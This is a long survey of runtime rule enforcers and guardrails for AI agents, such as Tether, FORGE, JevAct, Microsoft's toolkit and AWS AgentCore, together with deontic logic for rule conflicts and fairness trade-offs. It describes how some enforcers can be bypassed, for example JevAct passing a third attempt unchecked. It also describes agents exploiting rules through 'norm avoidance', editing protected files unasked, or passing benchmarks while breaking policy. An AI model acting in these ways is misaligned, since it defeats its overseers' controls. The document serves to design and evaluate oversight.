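In the other scenario, FORGE prevents Copilot Chat, a coding agent, from publishing code until the code passes security scans. The agent wrote a search function with a serious security flaw and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt, the agent ran the scan and repaired the flaw, and the next attempt succeeded. A scan counts only if it comes after the edits. The scanner may miss a flaw, in which case the rule won't stop the agent from publishing it.

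### What a verdict can depend on

Enforcers for agents differ mainly in how much information they have when they check an action. Progent (2025) controls an agent's privileges one call at a time, which suits a rule such as "no payment above $10,000". AgentSpec, also covered in the section on vehicles, divides each rule into a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. For the lender's payment rule, the trigger would be a payment request, the predicate would check the amount and the approval, and the enforcement action would send the payment to a loan officer. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes both systems as stateless, meaning they can't track data across several steps.

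Sistla and colleagues built Tether for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. These commands are harder to check than ordinary tool calls, because a command such as "run this script" doesn't show what the script will do. Tether first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into simple actions such as "copy" or "upload". If the rules permit all of these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests; otherwise it discards both.

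Tether also keeps a label for every file and updates it after each action. In this example, a list of servers is sensitive and a status report is initially public:

| Command | Verdict | Label of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Allowed | Public |
| Copy the server list into the report | Allowed | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Denied | Sensitive |

The agent uses exactly the same command for both uploads, so a stateless enforcer would have to allow both or deny both unless another program signaled that the file's content had changed.

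Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's learned guard, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's rules as text, it blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%).

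The 100% figure comes from favourable conditions. Sistla and colleagues included only runs in which Tether could model every action, which excluded those with background processes or database work. They also excluded attacks that can be detected only by judging what the content means, such as a malicious change to a program that the agent is allowed to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require such judgment. They refined the rules on runs from the benchmarks, so Tether would probably do worse in a new environment.

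The 4.7% false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. In 50 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which many companies would want to block. Another 17 involved searches that opened every file in a folder, including secret ones. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, about 98% of the runs that Tether blocked would be harmless.

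Sistla and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that Tether's rules guarantee seven properties for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machine. The proofs assume that Tether translates each command into the right actions. Sistla and colleagues did not prove this, but tested it with randomly generated file operations.

Some questions, such as whether a customer asked for a cancellation, can't be answered from files or database records. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a decision gate that runs before an agent changes a record. Code checks facts such as dates and amounts, then a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation and gives a probability for each answer. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 5%. If a check fails, JevAct returns the reason and lets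 the agent revise its proposal.

After two failed attempts, though, JevAct lets the next one through without a check, so an agent that keeps trying would get a forbidden payment through on the third attempt. JevAct therefore reviews actions but can't guarantee that a rule is followed, and it would be unsuitable for the lender's payment rule.

| System | What a verdict can depend on | A suitable rule for the lender |
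|---|---|---|
| Progent | The proposed call | No payment above $10,000 |
| AgentSpec | A test that a certain kind of action triggers | Hold a large payment and ask an officer |
| Tether | Labels that earlier actions have changed | No upload of a file into which the agent has copied income data |
| FORGE | Everything that may have influenced the action | No outside email that depends on both a valuer's report and income data |
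| JevAct | Recorded facts and a model's reading of the conversation | Remind the agent to confirm a cancellation with the customer |

A system further down the table isn't necessarily a better choice. The payment limit checks only the amount, so it has few ways to fail. FORGE needs a complete graph, and JevAct needs a model that interprets the conversation correctly.

### When blocking an action helps the agent

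Rules made the agent less useful on AgentDojo, but often made it more useful on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with a written company policy. Rules can help there because, as Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) explain in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the benchmark's airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. An agent can cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error and report success. In 78% of the failed runs they observed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Blocking the forbidden change gives the agent a reason and a chance to find a permitted solution.

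Four small checks, written in ordinary code, tested whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the agent was trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before changing it. With these checks, GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, succeeded in 42.0% of runs, up from 29.6%. In a repetition with three times as many runs, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. It rose most on tasks where a check blocked something, from 13.8% to 33.1%.

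In one task, a customer lies about the booking time to get a cancellation. With the checks, the agent handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs across several set-ups. Without them, no set-up succeeded more than once in 16 runs. The checks read the booking time from the database, so the customer's claim made no difference.

FORGE and JevAct produced similar gains on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% under Reddy and colleagues' checks and from 63.0% to 77.5% under FORGE, though the figures aren't exactly comparable because the two groups used different simulated customers. With FORGE, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate also rose, from 78.5% to 86.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. FORGE added little delay, typically reaching a verdict in less than a millisecond.

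A test of JevAct's parts suggests that most of the improvement comes from explicit code. GPT-4.1 completed 50% of the airline tasks on its own, 68% with the code checks, 57% with only the model's questions, and 72% with both. When JevAct returned every change once without checking it, success stayed at 50%, so a second attempt alone didn't help. The test ran each of 50 tasks once, so the difference between 68% and 72% is only two tasks. In a separate test with another agent model, random objections helped as much as JevAct's real ones.

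JevAct's largest gains came on telecom tasks, where agents often give up too early. It blocked an agent's first attempt to hand the customer to a human with required troubleshooting steps still undone, but let the next attempt through. All eight models improved, and the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three of its runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But the improvement disappeared in a test with a different model playing the customer. JevAct's questions also could not catch 42 of the 101 incorrect changes in a development set, because they covered the company's policy and not the customer's request.

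The checks in these studies failed to raise success for several reasons:

- The tools already enforced the policy. In the benchmark's retail tasks, forbidden requests usually cause an error anyway. Success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with Reddy and colleagues' checks, which is within the range of chance and partly due to a programming error. FORGE raised it by only about one percentage point.
- The check was wrong. The baggage check blocked 42 requests, and only two of them were real violations.
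- The agent didn't recover. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept running into the same block and failed all five runs.

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation check, which blocked 161 requests, all correctly. Their figures only partly support this. When they removed that check from a set of five, success fell by 2 points, perhaps because other checks blocked some of the same requests. Success rose when they removed any one of the other four. They also wrote the checks for the same 50 tasks they tested them on, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks.

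Rules translated by a language model can also fail. In FORGE, a language model translated the airline policy into Datalog five times. On three new tasks, two versions did as well as the hand-written rules, two blocked legitimate cancellations, and one failed a single run of a different task. The recorded runs used to check the translations contained no cancellation that the policy allowed, so a rule that was too strict looked correct.

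FORGE's two benchmarks help explain why rules make some agents more useful and others less. When FORGE blocked something, the agent still succeeded in 52 of 68 runs on the airline tasks (76%), compared with 36 of 151 harmless runs on AgentDojo (24%). The airline's rules describe a correct solution, so a block usually means the agent has made a mistake. The AgentDojo rules are general precautions against attackers, and they often block steps that the user needs.

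However, an agent can pass τ²-bench while breaking the policy, because the benchmark grades the final database and what the agent told the customer, but not every step in between. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids, yet 13 of those runs received full marks.

### Products from Microsoft and Amazon

Companies can already install software that enforces rules on agents. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced a free, open-source package that intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against rules written in Cedar, Rego or a simpler format. Microsoft reports that 99% of checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. The rule engine keeps no record of earlier actions, so other software has to supply any facts about them.

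Microsoft also says the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a well-known list of threats to AI agents and that its enforcement is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same verdict. But for one of these risks, an attacker changing the agent's goal, the toolkit relies on a classifier that judges intent. Such classifiers are normally learned models, so this protection probably has an error rate like that of other learned guards.

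Microsoft's Agent Control Specification standardizes where checks take place by defining eight points, including the user's input, the moments before and after each model call and tool call, and the final reply. At each point, the rules can allow the action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. A check of the final reply could in principle catch the hotel recommendations that escaped FORGE, if someone could write a rule for them. The specification is fail-closed, so an action doesn't go ahead if the check itself breaks down, whereas Reddy and colleagues' checks let the action through.

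The specification keeps no history. At every check, the program that runs the agent must pass in whatever the rules need, such as earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data. If the program leaves out the fact that the agent has read a confidential file, a rule about confidential files has no effect.

Amazon's service enforces rules at a gateway between agents and their tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in March 2026. A security team can change the rules without touching the agent's code. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the rules can refer to the user, the tool and the inputs of the call. Customers can write them in the Cedar policy language or describe them in English for translation into Cedar. The service then checks for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible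 to satisfy.

The service also accepts Dogwood, an open-source language that adds conditions on what has happened earlier in a session. A Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an agent does something, or keep total spending below a budget. It can also use scores from learned guards, such as the estimated probability that a text contains an attack. The lender could write its payment rule in Dogwood if the approval happens in the same session. The consent rule is harder because the consent usually dates from an earlier session, so another program would have to supply a record of it.

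Microsoft and Amazon document what these products can do, but their descriptions contain no measurements of how many violations the products prevent or how many harmless actions they block. Research results can't substitute for those measurements, because they depend heavily on the rules. With the same enforcer, the same agent completed 33% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo under one of FORGE's rule sets and 62% under the other. AWS customers can measure part of the effect by having the gateway log its verdicts without enforcing them. The lender could do this for a month and have staff judge the calls that the gateway would have blocked. It would learn how often the rules are too strict, but not whether the assistant would find another way to finish the task after a real block.

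## What happens when rules conflict?

An enforcer can apply all of its rules only if at least one course of action satisfies them all. Such a course of action may not exist, because lawyers, engineers, managers and ethicists often contribute to the same rule set with different aims.

Some rules contradict each other in every case they cover. Suppose the lender requires an answer to every application within five days, but also forbids any answer in the first seven. The lender will break one rule as soon as somebody applies, so one of them must be rewritten. Software that searches for such contradictions has to assume at least one application, because the lender breaks neither rule if nobody applies.

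Some rules conflict only in certain situations. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that helps patients dress. One rule protects the patient's privacy and another accommodates claustrophobia. They conflict only if a patient insists on keeping the curtains open while dressing. Both rules are reasonable, so the rule writer has to decide which one takes priority.

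An enforcer can also run out of acceptable actions when its rules are consistent, or even when it has only one rule. If a rule forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, and two frightened ghosts trap him in a corridor, he may have no compliant move left. Fairness shields face the same problem when neither accepting nor rejecting the next applicant keeps the gap within the limit. An enforcer that didn't plan far enough ahead to avoid such a situation has to choose the least bad violation.

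### Four ways to resolve one conflict

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* begins with a car behind a broken-down vehicle. The car must either cross the lane boundary to pass or stay in its lane and make no progress.

The simplest method is to let every prohibition override every permission, as Cedar does. If one rule permits passing obstacles and another forbids crossing the boundary, the car waits behind a stopped vehicle for as long as it stays there, even if the road is otherwise empty. This method is safe only when doing nothing is allowed. It fails when one rule requires an action that another forbids, which *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) calls a modality conflict. If the lender must erase a customer's file but the assistant has no permission to delete anything, refusing the deletion breaks the erasure rule.

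Ordered exceptions solve the car's problem directly:

```
IF a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane AND the other lane is clear
  THEN pass it and return
ELSE stay in the lane
```

But if a fallen tree blocks the lane the next day, the car waits again, because nobody has written an exception for trees. Rule writers can't list every exception. If each of ten rules might have to give way, there are 1,024 combinations to consider. An agent that learns by trial and error can also learn to exploit exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent brings about the conditions that switch a rule off. For example, if payments needed no approval while all loan officers were off duty, a payment agent could learn to delay payments until night.

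A third method is to let the more specific rule win. "Cross the boundary to pass a broken-down vehicle" is more specific than "never cross the boundary", so the car passes. But if the police ban all crossing on this road because rescue workers are in the other lane, the permission to pass is still more specific than the ban, so the car drives towards the workers. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, call this tie-breaker a red herring. In their logic, the more specific rule prevails regardless of timing only when the two rules don't contradict each other. For example, "you must cook" and "you must not cook vegetables" are compatible, since one can cook something else. When the rules do contradict each other, the later one wins, so a new general ban defeats an older specific duty. Their proofs cover one person's changing instructions,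 so when two authorities disagree, the lender still needs to know which one ranks higher.

The fourth method ranks the rules and chooses the plan with the least serious violation. A lexicographic ranking compares plans on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. The numbers below are invented, and the most important rule is on the left.

| Plan | Collision | Fails to return to its lane | Progress lost (tens of metres) | Seconds outside the lane | Combined |
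|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the vehicle | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0090 |
| Pass and return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0004 |
| Pass and stay in the other lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0109 |
| Squeeze past and hit its mirror | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1002 |

The car takes the option with the lowest combined number, so it passes and returns. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning* uses the same method with binary digits. It rounds each violation to one of a limited number of levels and joins the results into one number, which an ordinary optimiser can minimise. It is more common to weight each rule and add up the weighted violations, but suitable weights vary between situations, and badly chosen ones can make a collision acceptable if it saves enough time.

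A strict ranking works badly when acting always carries some risk of breaking the most important rule. Suppose a car has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision if it passes and none if it waits. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the car waits forever, whatever the lower rules favour. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) warns that an agent under a strict ranking may ignore its task and all lower rules for this reason. The paper uses a softer ranking, in which a large improvement on a lower rule can outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one. That seems more sensible for a car, but somebody has to decide how much extra collision risk a shorter wait is worth.

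Together, several minor duties can also outweigh a major one, even if none does alone. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) therefore combines the two approaches by giving each rule a level in a strict ranking and a weight within that level. If three minor duties have a weight of 1 each and a major duty at the same level has a weight of 3, breaking all three minor duties is as bad as breaking the major one.

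### Duties that arise only after a violation

These methods determine which rule gives way, but some rules apply only once another has been broken. Such rules are a classic problem in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It writes "p is obligatory when q holds" as $O(p\mid q)$, and a prohibition is an obligation not to do something:

$$F(p\mid q)\equiv O(\neg p\mid q).$$

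Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known version of deontic logic, can't handle ordinary conflicts, such as when you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but your child needs to go to hospital. Hatschka and colleagues note that in this logic, two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory. An enforcer based on it would require every possible action whenever two duties conflicted.

A duty that applies only after a violation is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Hatschka and colleagues illustrate it with three rules about a cottage:

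- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The seaside rule is an exception, so a fence by the sea violates nothing and can be any colour. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation. A white fence inland is better than a brown one, but it is still a violation. Rewriting the rule as "there may be a fence if it is white" would wrongly make that white fence permissible.

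Letting the more specific rule win has the same problem. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) discusses a well-known pair of rules: people ought not to kill, but anyone who does kill ought to do so gently. If the second rule overrode the first because it is more specific, a gentle killing would break no rule. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that preferring specific rules can interfere with the possibility of violating a norm.

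Such duties matter in practice because enforcers miss things. The lender's classifier for marketing emails, for example, let about 500 forbidden emails through. The lender might want the assistant to apologise within a day whenever this happens:

```
ALWAYS NOT forbiddenEmail
ALWAYS (forbiddenEmail IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 1 day] apology)
```

In ordinary temporal logic, the two lines together mean the same as the first alone. If no forbidden email goes out, the apology rule holds automatically. If one does go out, the combined formula is false whether or not the assistant apologises. A program that deletes redundant rules would therefore delete the apology rule. The lender can avoid this by checking each rule separately, so that a failure to apologise counts as a second violation.

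### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, built an enforcer based on defeasible deontic logic, a version that allows exceptions and rankings. They call it a normative supervisor. Its rules come in three strengths, as in this example about traffic lights:

```
turning right          ->   counts as proceeding
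red light              =>   do not proceed
red light and safe     ~>   turning right is permitted
```

The first arrow marks a conclusion that always follows, the second marks one that normally follows, and the third marks a rule that can only block an opposing conclusion. Turning right counts as proceeding, so it is normally forbidden at a red light, but the permission to turn right blocks this conclusion if the turn is safe. If two rules still conflict, the higher-ranked one applies.

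Before each action, the supervisor translates the current situation into facts, adds the rules, and passes both to a theorem prover, a program that works out which conclusions follow. The supervisor removes the actions that the prover finds forbidden, and the agent takes the best remaining one. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each by how much of the rule set it violates and recommends the one that violates the least. Unlike a shield, which has to be computed in advance, the supervisor does its reasoning while the agent is running, so the rules can change during that time.

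Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also used the supervisor during training, to punish forbidden actions. The test was a small Pac-Man game with one ghost. The rules required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and defined eating the ghost as a breach of that duty, although it earned extra points. Each set-up played 1,000 test games:

| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
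|---|---|---|
| No rules | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Supervisor during play only | 46.6% | 0 |
| Punishment during training only | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the violations, but the agent won many fewer games because it had never learned to play without eating ghosts. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back at the gate of a private road, when it could have chosen another route from the start. With both methods, the agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when it accidentally collided with the ghost just as it swallowed the pellet that makes ghosts edible.

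However, the training method has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the lender's assistant must ask for consent before marketing and, if it fails to ask, must at least include an opt-out link. It can ask, send an offer with a link, or send an offer without one, but it can take only one of these actions at a time, so the duty to ask implies a ban on both kinds of offer. In the supervisor's translation, this ban has no exceptions and defeats the duty to include a link. The assistant receives the same punishment for either offer, so it has no incentive to include the link.

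Ordinary conflicts cause a milder problem. If a driver may speed to take a dying child to hospital, the method treats speeding as fully compliant, which seems right. But it also doesn't punish an agent that created the conflict itself, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid such situations. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how much of the rule set an action violates.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) attaches penalties to violations and reports that this captures contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another obligation has been violated. If the penalty is 10 points for failing to ask and 3 for omitting the link, an offer made without asking loses 10 points with the link and 13 without it, so the agent still has a reason to include the link. As with other training methods, though, penalties only make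 violations less likely.

### Waivers and rules about rules

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies deontic logic to language-model agents. Its enforcer, AgenticRei, checks tool calls and messages between agents. It supports permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. It also supports meta-policies, which are rules that give one named rule priority over another.

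One of their examples is an agent that makes payments for a financial company. Slightly simplified, its rule set contains:

1. The agent must not make high-value payments.
2. The agent may make a high-value payment if the treasury authority has approved it.
3. Whenever the agent makes a payment under rule 2, it must file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days.
4. If the recipient is legally exempt, the agent doesn't have to file the report.
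5. Rule 2 overrides rule 1, and rule 4 overrides rule 3.

An unapproved payment to an exempt recipient remains forbidden, because the waiver cancels only the duty to report it. An approved payment to an ordinary recipient goes through, and AgenticRei registers the duty to report it. Approval counts only if it comes from the authority named in the policy. If the check fails for technical reasons, AgenticRei blocks the payment.

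In engines like Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, but the lender can get the same verdict in Cedar by adding "unless an officer has approved" to the prohibition. Joshi and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they consider such override rules inexpressible in these engines. AgenticRei's advantage is that the priority is a separate rule, so a company can control who may change it and record which version was in force. Cedar also has no built-in way to attach a duty to a permitted action or to waive that duty.

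AgenticRei can monitor whether the agent files the report but can't guarantee that it does. It notifies the agent of the duty, tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes. AgenticRei is also still a prototype, and it recognises approvals by the issuer's name without checking a cryptographic signature, so a forged approval could get through. Joshi and colleagues report that a decision takes less than 10 milliseconds, but they demonstrate the rules on worked examples and don't measure how well the rules work in a real company.

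Priorities can also conflict. If one manager ranks rule A above rule B and another ranks B above A, neither rule takes precedence. In the logic behind the normative supervisor, a rule set is consistent only if its ranking has no such loops. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that AgenticRei's language lacks a pre-deployment check for conflicts.

### Finding conflicts before deployment

SLEEC rules can be checked for conflicts. SLEEC@run.time, the care robot's enforcer, relies on a fixed order of exceptions within each rule, but that order doesn't show whether separate rules are compatible. Feng and colleagues translate the whole rule set into first-order logic and use a solver to determine whether any sequence of events could satisfy it. If none can, the solver's proof identifies the rules responsible, and their tool presents those rules in terms non-programmers can understand.

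Earlier tools for SLEEC compared only two rules at a time, which isn't enough. Suppose the lender has these three:

```
when ApplicationReceived then Answer within 5 days
no Answer before CreditCheck
no CreditCheck in the first 7 days after ApplicationReceived
```

The lender can follow any two of these rules together. Without the last rule, for example, it can run the credit check at once and answer the next day. When all three apply, it breaks at least one of them on every application.

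Feng and colleagues tested the method on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots and drones that detect tree diseases. They found 62 problems, including conflicts, redundant rules, overly strict rules and rules that failed to address a concern. A solver can't determine which of two conflicting rules should change, and a careless repair can create a new problem. If the lender dropped the credit check to meet its deadline, the rules would be consistent but the loans would be riskier.

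ActGov applies a similar check to rules that a language model has written for an AI agent. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe each tool call with a fixed set of fields, such as whether the call sends data outside and whether an argument comes from an untrusted source. Each field has only a few possible values. The developers also write down security requirements that the finished rules must never violate. For each requirement, a solver then searches for a counterexample:

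$$\exists r,v:\ \text{possible}(r)\,\land\,\text{rules}(r,v)\,\land\,\neg\,\text{requirement}(r,v)$$

Here $r$ is a combination of field values and $v$ is the verdict, allow or deny. The formula describes a counterexample, a case in which the rules produce a verdict that the requirement forbids. If the lender's rules allowed every payment to a trusted supplier, the solver would find a large, unapproved payment to one. When the solver finds a counterexample, the language model revises the rules. ActGov deploys them only when the solver finds no counterexample to any requirement.

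This guarantee covers only the requirements the developers wrote down, and it assumes the field values are correct. A language model fills in some of those fields while the agent is running, so a mistake there can still let a forbidden action through.

The check also doesn't show that the rules are useful, since a rule set that refuses everything could pass it. Zhang and colleagues had three language models write rules from the same examples, then tested each rule set on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on outside content. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded under any rule set, but the agent completed 53% of harmless tasks under the best set and only 28% and 32% under the others.

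With more examples and human review, the same agent completed 60% of tasks, compared with 77% without rules. When it used rules developed for AgentDojo, the benchmark in FORGE's tests, it completed only 10%. No attacks succeeded with those rules, mainly because they blocked almost everything unfamiliar.

### Fairness measures that can't all hold

Even a perfect solver can't repair some conflicts. Suppose the lender's assistant predicts which customers with late payments will default, and flags them for a debt-collection agency. The lender wants three quantities to be equal for groups A and B:

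- Precision, the share of flagged customers who do default.
- The miss rate, the share of defaulters whom the assistant doesn't flag.
- The false-positive rate, the share of paying customers whom it flags by mistake.

Equalized odds requires equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates. COMPAS violated it, according to Baumeister and colleagues. Requiring equal precision as well causes the conflict.

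Suppose 50% of the late payers in group A default, but only 20% of those in group B. The assistant has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups. With 200 customers in each group, the numbers have to be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who default | 100 | 40 |
| Defaulters flagged | 80 | 32 |
| All customers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Paying customers flagged by mistake | 20 of 100 | 8 of 160 |
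| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A paying customer from group A is four times as likely to hear from the debt collectors as one from group B. This follows from the definitions, however good the model is. If $b$ is the share of customers who default, then

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate}).$$

If precision and miss rate are the same for both groups, the false-positive rates can be equal only if the groups default equally often or the assistant never flags a paying customer.

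A ranking of the three measures only determines which one the lender gives up. The lender could flag more paying customers in group B until that group's false-positive rate also reached 0.20, but then only half of the flags in group B would be right. It could instead lower group A's rate to 0.05 and keep precision at 0.8, but the assistant would then miss 80 of the 100 defaulters in group A. An enforcer can apply either choice, but the lender has to decide which error does more harm. The lender could also make a flag less damaging, for example by offering flagged customers a payment plan before involving a collection agency.

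### Fairness monitoring against privacy

To monitor any of these measures, the lender has to know which group each customer belongs to. Baumeister and colleagues see fairness monitoring as a way to provide the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. But under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, the lender should collect as little personal data as possible, and group membership can be among the most sensitive data.

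Suppose the lender gives privacy priority and records applicants' group only if they agree. It approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. In group A, those who agree are typical of the whole group, so their approval rate is also 60%. In group B, applicants with better prospects are more willing to share the information, so 30 of the 40 approved applicants agree, but only 20 of the 60 rejected applicants do. The monitor counts 30 approvals among 50 applicants from group B, a rate of 60%, and reports no gap, although the true gap is 20 percentage points.

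If the lender gives fairness priority, it has to record the demographic group of people who refused to disclose it. Ranking the rules therefore leaves the lender with either an unreliable measurement of fairness or an unwanted use of sensitive data.

Restricting access to the group labels, or adding the privacy protection planned for FairMon, would make using the labels less intrusive, but the monitor would still need them.

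## How much of what people want can be written as rules?

Researchers who test AI agents often don't write down the rules the agents should follow. Hong and colleagues, who measured the effect of symbolic guardrails on three agents, also reviewed benchmarks for the safety and security of agents that use tools. They found 80 such benchmarks in papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and sorted them by whether they stated requirements precise enough to check an agent's actions against.

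| What the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Agents for one domain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) |
| Only a broad goal | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| Checkable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) |
| Checkable rules for a single task | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) |

The first two rows together make up 85% of the benchmarks. In one of these benchmarks, the agent should refuse to help forge a passport, but nothing in its instructions puts safety before the user's request. Another includes the instruction "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" without defining "unsafe".

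Unstated standards can also be inconsistent. Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rules behind a benchmark for sales software and found two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead was worth pursuing. No sensible rule fits both, because to pass, the agent had to refuse one on privacy grounds and answer the other.

Benchmarks reflect what researchers care about, so the 85% doesn't mean that companies lack written rules. A bank or a hospital usually has plenty.

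### How many precise rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues then took policies that contain precise requirements and asked how many of those requirements explicit logic could enforce. They used the airline policy from τ²-bench and the in-car assistant's policy. MedAgentBench, the medical benchmark, has no safety policy, so they had language models write one with 88 rules. They excluded sentences that only give information, requirements that an agent can't meet through its behaviour, and medical rules that make no sense with the available tools.

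| Policy | Sentences or rules | In scope | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). About two thirds only required comparing a tool call's details with the records, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other simple methods restrict the format of the agent's output, have the program itself ask the user for confirmation, or replace the agent's reply with a fixed text. Only five requirements, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking. None of these methods counts decisions across many people, so we can infer little from the 95% about fairness rules such as the one on the lender's approval gap.

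Hong and colleagues call the 74% a lower bound, because somebody may find a way to enforce more of these requirements. That seems right for these three policies, but the share is probably lower for everything people want from an agent. Two of the policies come from the few benchmarks that state precise rules, and the third comes from a process that began by asking a model for verifiable rules.

Of the medical policy's 88 rules, 31 were out of scope and 23 needed judgement, which left 34. The benchmark's software already enforced one of these. Ten more required medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug, though a hospital could add these with a pharmacist's help. The researchers programmed the remaining 23.

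In the study's tests with live agents, the guardrails removed every violation of the rules they covered, which their design guaranteed. The in-car benchmark's own policy score is a more independent measure because it relies partly on a language model's judgement, and it rose from 0.83 to 0.97. Task success also rose from 59% to 67% for the medical assistant. For the airline agent, it rose from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% with GPT-5. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so chance could explain both gains, and the guardrails could slightly reduce success on other tasks.

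### The rules that need judgement

The other 26% of the requirements in scope fall into four kinds:

- Style. A medical assistant must stay neutral and not offer medical judgement.
- No invented information. The airline agent may pass on only what the user or its tools have provided.
- Order of a conversation. The airline agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Temporal logic can express this order, but the steps are questions in a chat, and code can't reliably tell whether the agent has asked them.
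- Common sense. The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. People can disagree about what counts as asking.

A company can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". But that rule turns away a customer who writes "I want something for the day I lost". A button labelled "request compensation" would be just as exact and much less annoying for customers.

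### Agents with open-ended tasks

The five benchmarks with checkable rules for the agent each cover a single domain. Hong and colleagues think this is because a developer can list the rules for an airline agent with 16 tools but can hardly do so for an assistant that can run any program and visit any website.

Coding agents are a useful test case because software projects often give them written instructions. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, examined instruction files from 64 popular projects and found 1,361 rules. About 17% concern reasoning, communication or style. Another 38% concern the contents of files, which other software can often check. The remaining 45% concern commands, file access and network connections. ActPlane, an enforcer inside the operating system, is built for these rules.

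Explicit checks could therefore cover a good part of these rules too. But of the rules that software could check in principle, only 26% include everything the check needs. For example, an enforcer can't apply "Run the full test suite before committing" until somebody specifies which command runs the tests in that project. Other rules, such as a ban on updating outside software without approval, depend on the current conversation.

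A language model can fill in such details. It wrote rules that compiled for all 607 requirements in ActPlane's range, at about three cents each. But when Zheng and colleagues tested 38 of the requirements, ActPlane detected only 77% of the violations and intervened wrongly in 18 of 76 compliant runs, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

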